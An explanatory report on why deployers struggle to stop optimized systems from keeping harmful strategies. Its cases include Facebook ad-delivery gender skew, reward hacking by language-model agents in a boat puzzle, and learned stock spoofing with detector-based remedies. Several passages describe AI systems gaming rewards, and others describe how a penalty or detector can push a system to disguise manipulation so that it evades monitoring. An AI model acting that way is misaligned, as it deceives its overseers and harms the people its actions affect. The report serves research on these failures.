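# When Deployers Cannot Make an Optimized System Abandon a Harmful Strategy It Discovered

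## Who trains the system, who deploys it and what each can change

Many organisations use software that another company trained to choose who sees an advertisement, order a news feed, place trades or answer customers. The software learns from data how to score well on some measure, and it can learn behaviour that the organisation using it never asked for. For example, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, placed job ads on Facebook as an employer would and aimed them all at the same gender-balanced audience. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male, and ads for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female.

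The *developer* trains a system and sets its *objective*, the quantity the system maximizes, such as clicks, profit or a test score. The *deployer* uses the system for its own purposes, often without access to the training. In the lumber case, Facebook is the developer and the advertiser is the deployer, even though the system runs on Facebook's computers. A *discovered strategy* is a way of scoring well on the objective that optimization produced and nobody programmed or requested. A *lever* is anything a deployer can change to alter the system's behaviour, from a checkbox to a contract clause.

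An advertiser on Facebook supplies the text and image, picks the audience and says how much it will pay. The platform then decides which users in that audience see the ad, a stage called *ad delivery*. For each free slot on a user's screen, it holds an auction among the ads that could go there, and it can weigh each bid together with its own prediction of how relevant the ad is to that user. The advertiser only partly controls the bid. Under the default option described in *Pacing and Scheduling*, a documentation page from Facebook's owner, Meta, the company enters the ad in every relevant auction and adjusts the bid over the day. *Skew* is a demographic difference between the people who see the ad and the people who were eligible to see it.

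### How training produces a strategy nobody wrote

Reinforcement learning is training in which a system tries actions and comes to prefer those that earned more reward. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, used it on a puzzle small enough to follow by hand. A language model moves a boat around a circuit drawn as a text grid and earns points for crossing certain tiles in the direction of the arrows on them. The designers want the boat to complete laps, so the researchers kept an observed score, made up of the points that training maximizes, and a hidden score that tracks real progress around the course.

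In each round of training, the model made four attempts from the same starting position, and the training algorithm compared each attempt's total with the average of the four. Suppose the totals were 20, 18, 4 and −10 (invented figures). The average is 8, so the algorithm makes the actions in the first two attempts more likely and those in the other two less likely. If those first two attempts consisted of stepping onto an arrow tile, off it and on again, the model will do this more often. A run of full laps would have earned about 50, but the algorithm can't reinforce it if none of the attempts contains one.

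The trained models, which ranged from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, settled into rocking back and forth on a single tile, a behavior that no line of code describes. In the two largest, the observed score levelled off at about 22 while the hidden score ended near zero, although the largest model's run stopped before it had fully converged. Before training, the same models had scored near the floor with no such gap between the two measures, so training produced the gap.

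In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an agent playing a boat-racing video game circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the course, but scored on average 20% higher than human players. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, by contrast, researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit and found reward hacking harder to bring out by reinforcement learning than they had expected. They suspected that their choice of model family was the reason.

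Researchers call this *specification gaming* or *reward hacking* when the system scores highly on the stated measure in ways its designers did not intend. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write r* for what the developers want and r̃ for the substitute that training rewards. They call the difference, r* − r̃, the proxy gap. Reward hacking occurs when optimization shifts the system towards outputs that raise r̃ and lower r*.

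That definition considers only what the developer wants. A deployer may want something else, even when r̃ suits the developer. Facebook's algorithm may have been working as Facebook wanted when it sent lumber ads to men. Aleksandra Korolova, who worked on the 2019 study and a later one, told The Intercept that the company "may be overruling advertiser desires" for broad outreach in line with its own long-term business interests. A Facebook spokesperson replied that the system uses many signals to try to show people the ads that will interest them most, which does not contradict Korolova's claim. So a strategy can count as discovered without being a case of specification gaming, as long as optimization produced it and the deployer does not want it.

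### Coding faults and intended harms

A coding fault makes a program compute something other than what the programmer meant, and the programmer can correct it by finding the faulty line, but a discovered strategy has no such line. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe a simulated robot arm whose task was to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block over instead of stacking it. The learning algorithm worked as it should, and Krakovna and colleagues attribute the failure to the description of the task. The distinction between a coding fault and a discovered strategy can blur, as with their example of a simulated walking robot that exploited a simulator bug to hook its legs together and slide along the ground. Fixing the bug would stop that behavior, but they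 attribute the deeper problem to the designers' false assumption about the simulator's physics, and designers usually make more than one such assumption.

Sometimes the deployer intends the harm. In 2016 ProPublica journalists showed that an advertiser could buy housing ads on Facebook that explicitly excluded users by "ethnic affinity". Because the discrimination was in the advertiser's own instructions, the obvious remedy was to remove the option. Facebook did so in stages, and as part of a legal settlement it agreed to remove targeting by age and gender, among other things, for housing, employment and credit ads. Removing gender targeting stops employers from using it to exclude women, but also from using it to correct an ad that is shown too rarely to women.

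### Where a deployer can intervene

The table lists the points where a deployer might act and the kind of access each requires. "Outputs" here includes actions the system has proposed but not yet carried out.

| Lever | What the deployer changes | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and targeting | Audience, budget, text, images, data | Neither training nor outputs |
| Instructions | What a language model hears about its task and its limits | Neither |
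| Objective | A choice from the developer's menu, or a new reward | Neither for the menu; training for a new reward |
| Permitted actions | The tools, files or types of order within the system's reach | Outputs only |
| Outputs | Which results take effect, and in what order | Outputs only |
| Stop switch | Whether the system runs at all | Neither, though knowing when to use it takes sight of the outputs |
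| Supplier | Whose system to use | Neither |
| Contract | What the developer must do or disclose | Neither; it can reach the training through the developer |

Most of the table needs no access to training, which sounds encouraging for deployers. The trouble is how much the easy levers move.

A US state agency tried two of Google's objectives while advertising a website for people starting businesses. It wanted women and men to see the ads equally often. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) examined the agency's campaigns on Google Search, which an outside marketing vendor had set up. One campaign told Google to maximize clicks, and 55% of its views went to men, counting only users to whom Google had assigned a gender. Another had the same settings but maximized conversions, meaning further clicks on the website that signalled real interest, and it did not consistently favor either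 gender. The choice of objective therefore seems to matter, even when someone else decides which objectives are available.

Corpus and Koenecke then used targeting, splitting the clicks budget into separate campaigns for men and for women. Spending was nearly equal, but men still received 52.2% of the views, probably because women cost more to reach. The price per thousand views also rose. A cheaper version that also included users of unknown gender left the male share at 54.7%, with a margin of error that includes the original 55%.

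A change in settings can also take time to show results. According to Google's *Allow a bid or budget strategy time to learn*, an automated bid strategy may need two or three conversion cycles (each the time from a click to the action the advertiser wants) to calibrate after certain changes.

Instructions are the natural way to change a language model's behavior, and they partly worked in the boat puzzle. Çağatan and Zhao told one large model, which they had not trained on the puzzle, that its goal was to complete laps, and its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. In this puzzle, switching models helped more than explaining the task. A sister model that reasons at length before acting scored 48 without being told the goal.

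Limits on permitted actions look more effective in the one direct measurement. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 leading models on tasks with tools and found that they exploited loopholes in 0% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the model. Simple hardening of the environment cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points (87.7% in relative terms) with no loss in task success. A deployer who controls the workspace can harden it without changing the model, but this closes only the loopholes that somebody has thought of. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) trained models against a code test with three known loopholes and found that when some were blocked, the models moved to whatever gaps still earned reward.

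A deployer can filter or reorder outputs only if it sees them before users do. A business can read a language model's draft before it goes to a customer. An advertiser can follow a campaign's figures almost in real time, but they count views that have already happened, and they may leave out the relevant demographic breakdown. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) noted that in 2021 Facebook broke down its figures by age and gender, while LinkedIn did neither.

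A stop switch ends the useful work along with the harm, and it is harder to test than it seems. In another of Çağatan and Zhao's puzzles, a model scored very well for not avoiding the tile that shuts it down, but its written reasoning showed that it had treated the tile as an item to collect.

The deployer's remaining options are the choice of supplier and the contract. Imana and colleagues ran the same pairs of job ads on two platforms and found gender skew on Facebook but none on LinkedIn, so an employer could in principle have moved its ads to LinkedIn. The agency advertising on Google Search had fewer alternatives because Google held an estimated 90% of the search market. A contract is the only option in the table that could give an outside deployer a say over training, and a small advertiser lacks the bargaining power to negotiate one.

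### No lever, a failed lever or an unused one

A harmful strategy can persist for different reasons, and each calls for a different remedy. The deployer may lack the necessary control. US employers, for example, cannot copy the agency's split budget because the platforms do not permit demographic targeting of job ads. In other cases the deployer has an option to try, but it fails wholly or in part, as the instruction to complete laps did. Developers' attempts can fail too. Çağatan and Zhao had full control of training and tried finer-grained rewards, prompts that urged exploration and a bonus for randomness, but the models kept settling into shortcuts.

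Sometimes the party that can change a system does not do so. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in February 2025 that Facebook's algorithm reinforced gender stereotypes in showing job ads and that Meta should have monitored and adjusted it, as Dotto reported in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. The advertisers could not adjust the algorithm themselves.

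Cost makes it harder to tell whether a deployer cannot change the system or chooses not to. If a measure works but doubles the price, a deployer who will not pay for it has declined to use it, though a public agency on a fixed budget might fairly say it had no choice.

The sorting also changes when one company is both developer and deployer. Meta trains the algorithms that order the Facebook and Instagram feeds and runs them in its own apps for its own purposes. It can change the objective, the outputs and the settings, so it can't credibly claim that it lacks the means to fix a problem. Pressure to do so has to come from outside, and in October 2025 it came from a court in Amsterdam. Users could already choose their feed. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court ordered Meta to make that choice permanent, so that it would persist when a user moved to another section or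 restarted the app. The penalty for not complying was €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Theory can prove that a strategy will persist under stated assumptions, but not that a particular product meets them. Simulations let researchers see every reward and rerun events with one thing changed, but only in a market or racecourse they built. Laboratory tests use real models on artificial tasks, and their results may not hold when the tasks change. Thaman found that models with almost no exploits on standard tasks had more on harder versions.

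Outside audits examine the live system with real users. An auditor who runs paired ads at the same time to the same audience can attribute skew to the platform's algorithm with some confidence, but cannot see inside the algorithm or use controls that ordinary advertisers lack. A legally imposed change is valuable because it forces the developer to use a control that no outsider has, though there is usually no unaffected comparison group. Field experiments have a comparison group because they randomly assign people to different versions, but they cover only the people who took part and the weeks the experiment ran.

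Case reports record real harm and what operators did about it, but they are biased because many incidents never become public and the company involved often writes the account. Legal texts specify who has the right or duty to intervene, but not whether anyone does or whether the intervention works.

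## Why an optimized system keeps a strategy its deployer rejects

An optimized system keeps a strategy as long as no other strategy available to it scores higher on its objective. A deployer's disapproval has no effect unless the deployer changes the objective, changes what the system can do, or shuts the system down. Economists have long studied a similar problem among people, in which a *principal*, such as an employer, relies on an *agent* whose incentives capture only part of what the principal wants. In the theory below, the system is the agent and the principal is whoever the system is supposed to serve, which here means the deployer.

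### What happens to values the objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by L attributes, and the principal wants more of each. Resources are limited, so eventually getting more of one attribute requires giving up some of another. The agent's objective includes only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. The agent increases the value of this objective bit by bit, and the proofs don't depend on which optimization algorithm it uses.

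Their example is a recommender feed whose designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of these four attributes. The sum of their squares can't exceed 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and screen space. Well-being is extremely hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, so the objective counts only revenue and engagement. The figures in this table are invented to fit those rules, and no attribute can go below zero.

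| Stage | Ad revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective rises throughout. Total value also rises at first, because the early gains in revenue and engagement reduce diversity and well-being only slightly, but it later falls below its starting level. A deployer who judged the system by its early results would think it was a success.

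Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If some diversity remained, giving up a little of it would free resources for more revenue. That would raise the objective, so the process would not yet have settled.

Driving an omitted attribute to its minimum need not be a disaster if that minimum is high. Their main theorem gives two conditions under which it is a disaster. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, which tends to be true when each attribute has diminishing returns. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. Total value then ends up below any chosen level, whichever J attributes the objective contains. The first condition is also necessary, because without it the result does not hold for some incomplete objective.

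The theorem applies only partly to ad delivery. An audience can't be less than 0% female, so the loss has a limit. The theorem's assumption that attributes compete matters more than this limit. If women cost more to reach, as they probably did in the state agency's Google Search campaigns, a system that maximizes clicks can get more of them by giving up gender balance. If balance didn't reduce clicks, this argument would give no reason to expect skew.

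The same model suggests two remedies, both of which require the principal to have some control over the system. The first is to hold every omitted attribute at its starting value, so that any gain in the objective is a real gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that this is hard to build, since the system would have to protect a large set of attributes that nobody has listed. The second is for the principal to check the results at regular intervals and then keep the objective, replace it or switch the system off. If the system might waste resources, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately, for a gain of zero. If it wastes nothing, the principal can do better by writing an objective around the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resource, and revising it before the system has moved far. Combining the two remedies leads, in theory, to the best state available.

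An outside deployer can rarely rewrite the objective, so the remaining option is to shut the system off. The right moment to do this in the table is midway, when the total value is 20. The deployer can recognise that moment only by measuring diversity and well-being, which the objective omits because they were hard to measure.

### Contracts with gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that even a better objective would be incomplete, for much the same reasons that nobody can write a complete contract. A complete contract would state the agent's reward for every action in every possible situation. But people can't foresee every situation, drafting costs money, and some things that matter can't be proved in court. Designers similarly overlook circumstances, decide that covering them isn't worth the engineering, or want behavior that no known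 method can teach. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, where a complete contract would need the right reward for every pair of input and output, and there are far too many pairs to list.

Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom fill them with unwritten obligations, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call *implied terms*. They give the example of a robot rewarded for each box it carries across a room. If a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over, because vases aren't part of its reward and it has no implied terms. A human mover with the same contract would walk around the vase, knowing that breaking it could mean a bill, a lost job or embarrassment.

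A general rule against disturbing things would not be enough either. The boxes might hold medical equipment that injured patients urgently need, in which case nobody would care about the vase. Holding every omitted attribute constant has the same problem, because the deployer would sometimes gladly give one of them up.

Designers leave some gaps in the reward deliberately. They release systems expecting to revise the reward later, just as people sign incomplete contracts expecting to renegotiate once they know more. This is a reasonable plan for a developer, but it works for a deployer only if the developer agrees to make the revision.

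Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use a 1991 model by the economists Holmström and Milgrom to consider what a principal should do about a value it can't measure. In the model, an agent divides its effort among several tasks, only some of which are measurable. A stronger reward for the measurable tasks pulls effort away from the others, so it can be better to weaken or drop that reward, even when the measurement is accurate. For example, paying teachers by their students' test scores encourages test preparation at the expense of creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may produce better teaching.

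This suggests that an advertiser who can't add gender balance to a platform's objective might still choose a less aggressive objective or cap the spending behind it. Under the model, though, the freed effort won't necessarily go where the deployer wants. Unlike a teacher on a fixed salary, who may care about creativity for its own sake, an ad auction has no motive to pursue anything outside its objective.

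Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also use the economists Aghion and Tirole's distinction between *formal authority*, the right to make a decision, and *real authority*, the capacity to put it into effect. The distinction fits the deployer's position well. An employer on Facebook has the right to decide that its ads for lumber jobs should be shown to women and men alike, but the platform controls who sees them.

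### Harm that exists only in the sequence

Deployers who can't change an objective may try to restrict what the system can do. This fails if the harm comes from combining actions that are harmless on their own. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas worked out such a case for stock trading in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*.

An exchange keeps an *order book*, a list of offers to buy or sell that no one has accepted yet. A trader who places a *limit order* sets a price and waits for someone to accept it, while a *market order* trades immediately at the best price on the other side. The *best bid* is the highest price a waiting buyer offers, the *best ask* is the lowest price a waiting seller will accept, and the *spread* is the gap between them. A *market maker* is a firm that posts limit orders to buy and to sell and earns the spread. Its main risk is that the price will move against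 its inventory, the shares it holds or owes. *Spoofing* is placing orders one intends to cancel, so that other traders misread supply or demand.

Traders watch the balance of the book. If V_b is the number of shares waiting at the best bid and V_a the number at the best ask, then the *volume imbalance* is

ω = (V_b − V_a) / (V_b + V_a)

which lies between −1 and 1. Cartea and colleagues call the book buy-heavy when ω is above 1/3, sell-heavy when it is below −1/3, and neutral in between. In Nasdaq data from April 2023, buyers sent more market orders when the book was buy-heavy, apparently expecting the price to rise. That made it easier to sell. A limit order to sell Cisco shares had a 0.9% chance of filling within a second in a sell-heavy book and a 3.8% chance in a buy-heavy one.

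In the model, a learning algorithm trades for the market maker. At each step it can place a small or large limit order to buy or sell, send a market order to buy or sell, or do nothing. Unfilled limit orders lapse before the next step. None of these actions is spoofing. The algorithm's payoff at each step is the change in the firm's wealth minus αq², where q is its inventory and α is its *inventory aversion*, which sets how heavily inventory is penalized. The objective is the sum of these payoffs over time, with later ones counting for less.

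Suppose the algorithm holds two units of Cisco in a sell-heavy book. Two ordinary attempts to sell, one second apart, would succeed less than 2% of the time if the book stayed sell-heavy. The algorithm can instead start by placing a large order to buy. In the model, this makes the book buy-heavy and other traders respond. A second later, when the large order has lapsed, the algorithm places a sell order that has a 3.8% chance of succeeding. Nobody programmed the algorithm to combine these orders, but together they meet the model's definition of spoofing.

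When spoofing, the market maker risks having its large order filled. With the Cisco figures, the chance of this is 4%, and one more unit of inventory would raise the penalty from 4α to 9α. A market maker that is more averse to holding inventory therefore gains less from spoofing, and above some value of α spoofing is never optimal. A filled limit order earns half the spread and a market order costs half of it, so as the spread shrinks, it becomes better to sell at once with a market order. At a spread of zero, spoofing is no longer part of the optimal strategy.

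The main theorem gives a test for this that needs only the chances of limit orders filling. Sell orders must be more likely to fill than buy orders when the book is buy-heavy, and the reverse must hold when it is sell-heavy. Each kind of order must also become steadily easier or harder to fill as the book tilts. If these conditions hold, the optimal strategy spoofs for some range of α. Cartea and colleagues checked Apple, Amazon, Cisco, Intel, Microsoft and Tesla at steps of half a second, one second and five seconds, and report that every case passed, although one published figure for Tesla misses the steady ordering by 0.0001. They estimated the chances by following hypothetical orders through historical data, so they tested market conditions without running an algorithm on Nasdaq.

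The basic model assumes that a large order always tilts the book. When Cartea and colleagues relaxed this assumption, the result still held for most of the stocks even if the order failed 20% to 50% of the time. For Cisco and Intel, it withstood failure rates of only 4% to 20%, depending on the length of the step. It is also uncertain how long the opportunity would last. García Arenas (2025), in *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, a thesis that revises the model, notes that other traders may adapt to the algorithm and so change the probabilities on which the test relies.

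### Why banning single actions misses the harm

A firm trying to prevent this by deleting an action would have to choose which one. Placing large limit orders and selling after trying to buy are both ordinary parts of market making. Banning cancellations would not help either, because a trader on Nasdaq can set a time limit on an order and let it expire. Removing large orders would stop spoofing in the model, but Cartea and colleagues point out that real spoof orders can sit away from the best price, arrive after the genuine order or appear on a different exchange.

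Defining the offence by the trader's intent can also miss some manipulation. The US Dodd–Frank Act, which covers commodities, defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. In the model, it is sometimes more profitable if the large order does fill, because the algorithm can quickly resell the shares in the order book it has just tilted. In an example using Amazon data at five-second steps, the sequence was optimal only when this was true. García Arenas therefore calls the whole family of strategies quote-based manipulation and reserves "spoofing" for cases where the trader would prefer the large order not to fill, though the effect on other traders is the same in both cases.

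A useful control would have to either examine the sequence of what the firm held, which orders it had just placed and how they changed the book, or change which strategy is optimal. A trading firm that sets its own algorithm's objective can do the latter by raising α, but the proof is of limited help in choosing a level. The published formula puts the level of α above which the theorem rules out spoofing at more than 0.6 times the spread for any stock. Cartea and colleagues say that in practice α must be several orders of magnitude smaller than the spread, or the firm won't make markets at all. Spoofing may well stop far below the proven level, but the firm would have to solve the model for its own stocks to find out where.

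Adding a second market maker changes how often each algorithm spoofs. Cartea and colleagues gave two algorithms different levels of inventory aversion and counted spoofing sequences over 50 steps. With Amazon data, half-second steps and no starting inventory, the two averaged 27 and 15 sequences when each traded alone. When they had trained separately and then traded in the same market, the averages rose to 31 and 33, because each could exploit a tilt the other had created. When they kept learning while trading together, the averages were 21 and 32.

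Competition didn't always make things worse. When both algorithms began with four units to sell, continued learning cut the first's average from about 15 to 1 and the second's from 32 to 15. But the first could still profit from order books that the second had tilted. A monitor that examined each firm's orders separately would miss this, and a firm that stopped its own algorithm from spoofing might still benefit from a competitor's spoofing.

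### When a penalty works

If no single action is worth banning, a penalty on the outcome looks attractive because it changes the optimal strategy without anyone having to list the forbidden sequences of actions. *Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order Driven Markets*, by Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang, models a trader who spoofs knowingly and may have to pay a fine. In a simulation of selling 9,000 Intel shares in five minutes, spoofing with no fine brought in about $3,600 more on average. As the expected fine rises, the optimal strategy involves less spoofing, and beyond some point none.

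The expected fine is the fine multiplied by the chance of detection. For example, a hypothetical strategy gains 100 and carries a fine of 500, while dropping it earns zero.

| Version of the strategy | Chance of detection | Cost of disguise | Expected fine | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 10% | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Open | 30% | 0 | 150 | −50 |
| Disguised | 5% | 20 | 25 | 55 |

The system keeps the strategy at a 10% chance of detection and drops it at 30%, with a break-even point of 20%. But if it can find a disguise that lowers its reward by 20 and cuts the chance of detection to 5%, the strategy becomes worthwhile again. Even at the original 10%, the disguised version is better than the open one, with a net reward of 55 rather than 50. So a penalty too weak to stop the behavior can still lead the system to hide it, and a deployer who counted only detected cases would see an improvement.

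The deployer could make the disguised version unprofitable by raising the chance of detecting it above 16% or the fine above 1,600. These thresholds assume that the system's best alternative earns nothing. A gentler option is to make an acceptable strategy more profitable than the disguised one, which earns 55. If an acceptable strategy earned 60, the system would choose it even if the fine and the detector stayed the same.

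This all assumes that the fine counts in the system's objective. If a trading algorithm learns from trading profit while the legal department pays the fines, it records a gain of 100 every time. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) analyses a related gap, in which the agent's losses stop when its task ends but the principal's continue. An AI assistant that gives a disastrous answer loses, at worst, the rest of the conversation, while the user may live with the consequences for much longer. A penalty that arrives after the agent's reward is settled can't affect what it does, however large the penalty is. A deployer who has no access to the reward can't add the penalty to it and must persuade the developer to do so.

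### From the best strategy to a real system

These arguments describe the best strategy for a given objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the agent eventually pushes its objective as high as it can go, and Cartea and colleagues assume that the algorithm finds the optimal strategy. Some standard learning methods have been proven to find it, but the proofs cover a single learner in a stable environment with enough time to experiment, and they generally don't hold when several algorithms learn at once. Simulated agents have learned to spoof, which shows that at least some learning methods can find the strategy, something the theorem alone could not show.

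When penalties are rare, training may not reach the optimal strategy. In the boat puzzle, each round of training compared four attempts. If a fine is applied 10% of the time, about 66% of rounds will have no fine, and in those rounds the forbidden strategy seems to have no downside. The average fine approaches its expected value over many rounds, but it may not in a short training run. A system could then keep a strategy that the fine was large enough to deter, or drop one that was still worth using despite the fine.

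The system in the boat puzzle also fell short of its own optimum, since rocking on one tile earned less than half the points that full laps would have. This weakens the theory as a prediction, because a real system may never find the harmful optimum. It also means that a penalty or a better alternative that is large enough in theory may not make a system abandon a strategy it has already learned.

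## Simulated trading agents that learn market manipulation

A learning algorithm can learn to spoof by trial and error when its only goal is to make money. Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, showed this in a simulated stock market. Within ten simulated days of training, an agent using a standard learning method found the kind of strategy that Cartea and colleagues proved can be optimal. Byrd then tried three ways to prevent the spoofing.

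### A market in which spoofing pays

The simulated market has three kinds of background trader. Five hundred place random bids and offers around a private estimate of the share's value. Another 500 buy when the price is below their own estimate and sell when it is above. The last ten, the ones a spoofer can mislead, are fast traders that predict short-term price moves from the balance of the order book. The agent under study has a faster connection to the exchange than any of them.

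Byrd first wrote a spoofing program by hand to check that spoofing was profitable in this market. The program buys shares and places further bids just below the best bid. The fast traders treat these bids as demand and push the price up. The program keeps moving its bids so that they stay close to the best bid without being filled, then sells its shares and cancels the bids. Byrd ran 1,160 simulated days, including runs of an honest version for comparison, and spoofing made money at every setting tried. The order-book traders lost money, while the other thousand traders gained a little, presumably because the order-book traders had been exploiting them before.

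Byrd also used the program's records to train a spoofing detector. Each trader's log of orders and cancellations was cut into runs of 20 actions, and a neural network learned to separate the spoofer's runs from the other traders'. The network's output, Θ, is a number between 0 (no sign of spoofing) and 1. The final version needs to know only whether each action places or cancels an order, and whether that order is to buy or to sell. On runs held back from training, it missed one of about 17,000 spoofing runs and wrongly flagged 36 runs by other traders.

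That is very accurate, but all the spoofing examples came from one program. In the model by Cartea and colleagues, the misleading order lapses without leaving a cancellation in the log, so a detector that relies on the pattern of orders and cancellations might miss it.

### The agent that was free to spoof

Byrd then replaced the hand-written program with an agent that uses *Q-learning*. This method keeps a table with an estimate, Q, of the long-run reward from each action in each situation, and corrects the estimate each time it tries the action. The situation is a set of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent holds shares and whether it has unfilled orders. The agent has six possible actions:

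- buy at once at the available price
- offer to buy slightly below the current price
- cancel that offer and make a new one
- cancel all open orders
- sell everything
- do nothing

The reward is the dollar gain or loss when the agent sells its shares, minus a small charge for each message to the exchange. The reward has no term for spoofing. Each agent trained for ten simulated days, and Byrd then measured its results over ten more days of trading.

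The unrestricted agent's average detector score was 0.755. A fixed set of spoofing rules using the same actions scored 0.842, and a fixed set of honest rules scored zero. The honest rules earned $517 a day. The agent earned $61,764 a day when its offers to buy were for 2,500 shares and $120,997 when they were for 1,500. At most order sizes, it did better than the spoofing program Byrd had written by hand.

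### Three remedies

The simplest remedy was to limit the agent's actions. Byrd trained an agent that could only buy or sell immediately, or do nothing. It couldn't spoof because it couldn't leave an order waiting in the order book.

The second remedy changes the reward. When the agent closes a profitable position, the training program multiplies the profit r by one minus the detector's score for the last 20 actions:

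r′ = r × [1 − Θ(a₀:a₁₉)]

If the detector score is 0.9 and the agent makes a profit of $1,000, it receives the full $1,000 in its trading account but learns as if it had made only $100.

The third remedy, *reranking*, acts before an order goes out. The agent normally picks actions at random, with higher chances for those with higher Q. Reranking adds each possible action a to the 19 most recent ones, asks the detector to score the resulting run, and shrinks that action's Q accordingly. In situation s, the chance of choosing action a becomes

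P(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) × [1 − Θ(a, a₀:a₁₈)]) / Σⱼ exp(Q(s,j) × [1 − Θ(j, a₀:a₁₈)])

where the sum runs over all the available actions j.

Suppose an agent can choose between a spoofing step with a Q of 3 and an honest sale with a Q of 1 (invented figures). Without reranking, it takes the spoofing step 88% of the time. If the detector scores that step at 0.9 and the sale at zero, the figure falls to 33%. Even a score of 1 only lowers it to 27%, so reranking makes an action less likely but doesn't rule it out. When Q is negative, the formula makes a flagged action more likely, because multiplying a negative number by a factor between zero and one moves it towards zero. A firm could avoid both problems by giving any action above some score a probability of zero, which Byrd did not test.

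The table gives average daily results. The last column is the average loss of each order-book trader except the one closest to the exchange.

| Agent | Profit | Detector score | Loss per order-book trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest fixed rules | $517 | 0.000 | $1,654 |
| Unrestricted | $61,764 | 0.755 | $756,587 |
| Restricted actions | $405 | 0.000 | $1,776 |
| Changed reward | $19,987 | 0.072 | $86,130 |
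| Reranking | $21,871 | 0.043 | $83,964 |

In the unrestricted row, the profit is for orders of 2,500 shares, while the score is an average over six order sizes. On these figures, reranking reduced the agent's profit by 65%. But the unrestricted agent's profit ranged from $23,644 to $120,997 depending on order size, and Byrd doesn't give the size that the reranked agent used, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 8% to 82%.

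### One detector as both guide and judge

Byrd concludes that the two guided agents earned high profits without learning to spoof. The main evidence is their low scores from the same detector that guided them. Their scores would also have fallen if they had switched to a kind of manipulation that the detector misses. Byrd acknowledges that the study equates spoofing with a high score and that guidance can only inhibit behavior the detector recognizes.

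The other traders' losses give some reason to doubt the conclusion. Honest trading in this market earned around $500 a day, and the guided agents earned about 40 times that. The order-book traders in the table each lost less than $1,800 a day to an honest agent but about $84,000 to the reranked agent, roughly half of what they lost to the fixed spoofing rules. The other thousand traders gained, as they did when the hand-written program spoofed. The guided agents may have spoofed occasionally, since an average score can be low even when a few scores are high. They may also have found another way to mislead the same traders. Either would explain these gains and losses better than honest trading does.

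A fairer test would use a second detector, trained on a different spoofer, only for grading. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), Wang and Wellman found in 2020 that spoofers can adapt to evade a series of improved detectors, but their spoofing becomes less effective as they adapt. A detector may therefore be useful even when it can't eliminate spoofing, because it makes the remaining manipulation less profitable.

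### What a buyer of a finished agent could use

Only the developer, or a trading firm that trains its own agents, can change the reward. Removing actions is easier, because a firm that controls the connection between the agent and the exchange can refuse to pass on certain orders. In Byrd's simulated market, blocking those orders reduced profit to about what the honest rules earned. A market maker would lose far more, because its business depends on leaving orders in the book.

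Reranking seems the most promising option for a firm that has bought a finished agent, because it doesn't require retraining. The firm would need its own record of recent orders, a manipulation detector, and the agent's Q-value for every available action. The supplier might not reveal the Q-values. If the firm sees only the order the agent proposes, it can block that order but can't choose the next-best one.

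But Byrd applied reranking while the agent was still learning, so the agent may never have discovered how profitable a full spoofing sequence could be. A purchased agent's table might already contain that information. Testing that case would require switching off the trained unrestricted agent's learning and then adding reranking. Byrd also did not test the first remedy on a trained agent, since the restricted agent had only three actions from the start of its training.

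Intervening late could cause losses. If the detector let the misleading bids through and then flagged their cancellation, the bids would stay in the market, where other traders could fill them. Byrd suspects that accidental fills caused the unrestricted agent's rare but catastrophic losses. A firm that added a filter would need to be able to cancel the agent's open orders itself at any time.

### Collusion without communication

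Several agents can also cause harm together. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) describes a simulated market in which trading agents learned to hold back from competing with each other, even though they could not communicate and each maximized only its own profit.

A new asset trades in each period and expires at the end of it. A few informed traders know what it will be worth. *Noise traders* buy or sell at random, and *information-insensitive investors* respond to the price but not to news about the asset. A market maker sets the price to balance the cost of holding inventory against the cost of mispricing the asset. An informed trader's profit is the asset's value minus its price, multiplied by the amount bought.

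Buying more raises the price for everyone, so traders have an incentive to collude. Suppose an asset is worth 12 more than its usual price, there are two informed traders, and each unit they buy raises the price by 1. These figures are invented, but the example follows the model's formulas with the noise left out.

| Situation | A buys | B buys | Price rise | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
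| Competition | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Cartel | 3 | 3 | 6 | 18 | 18 |
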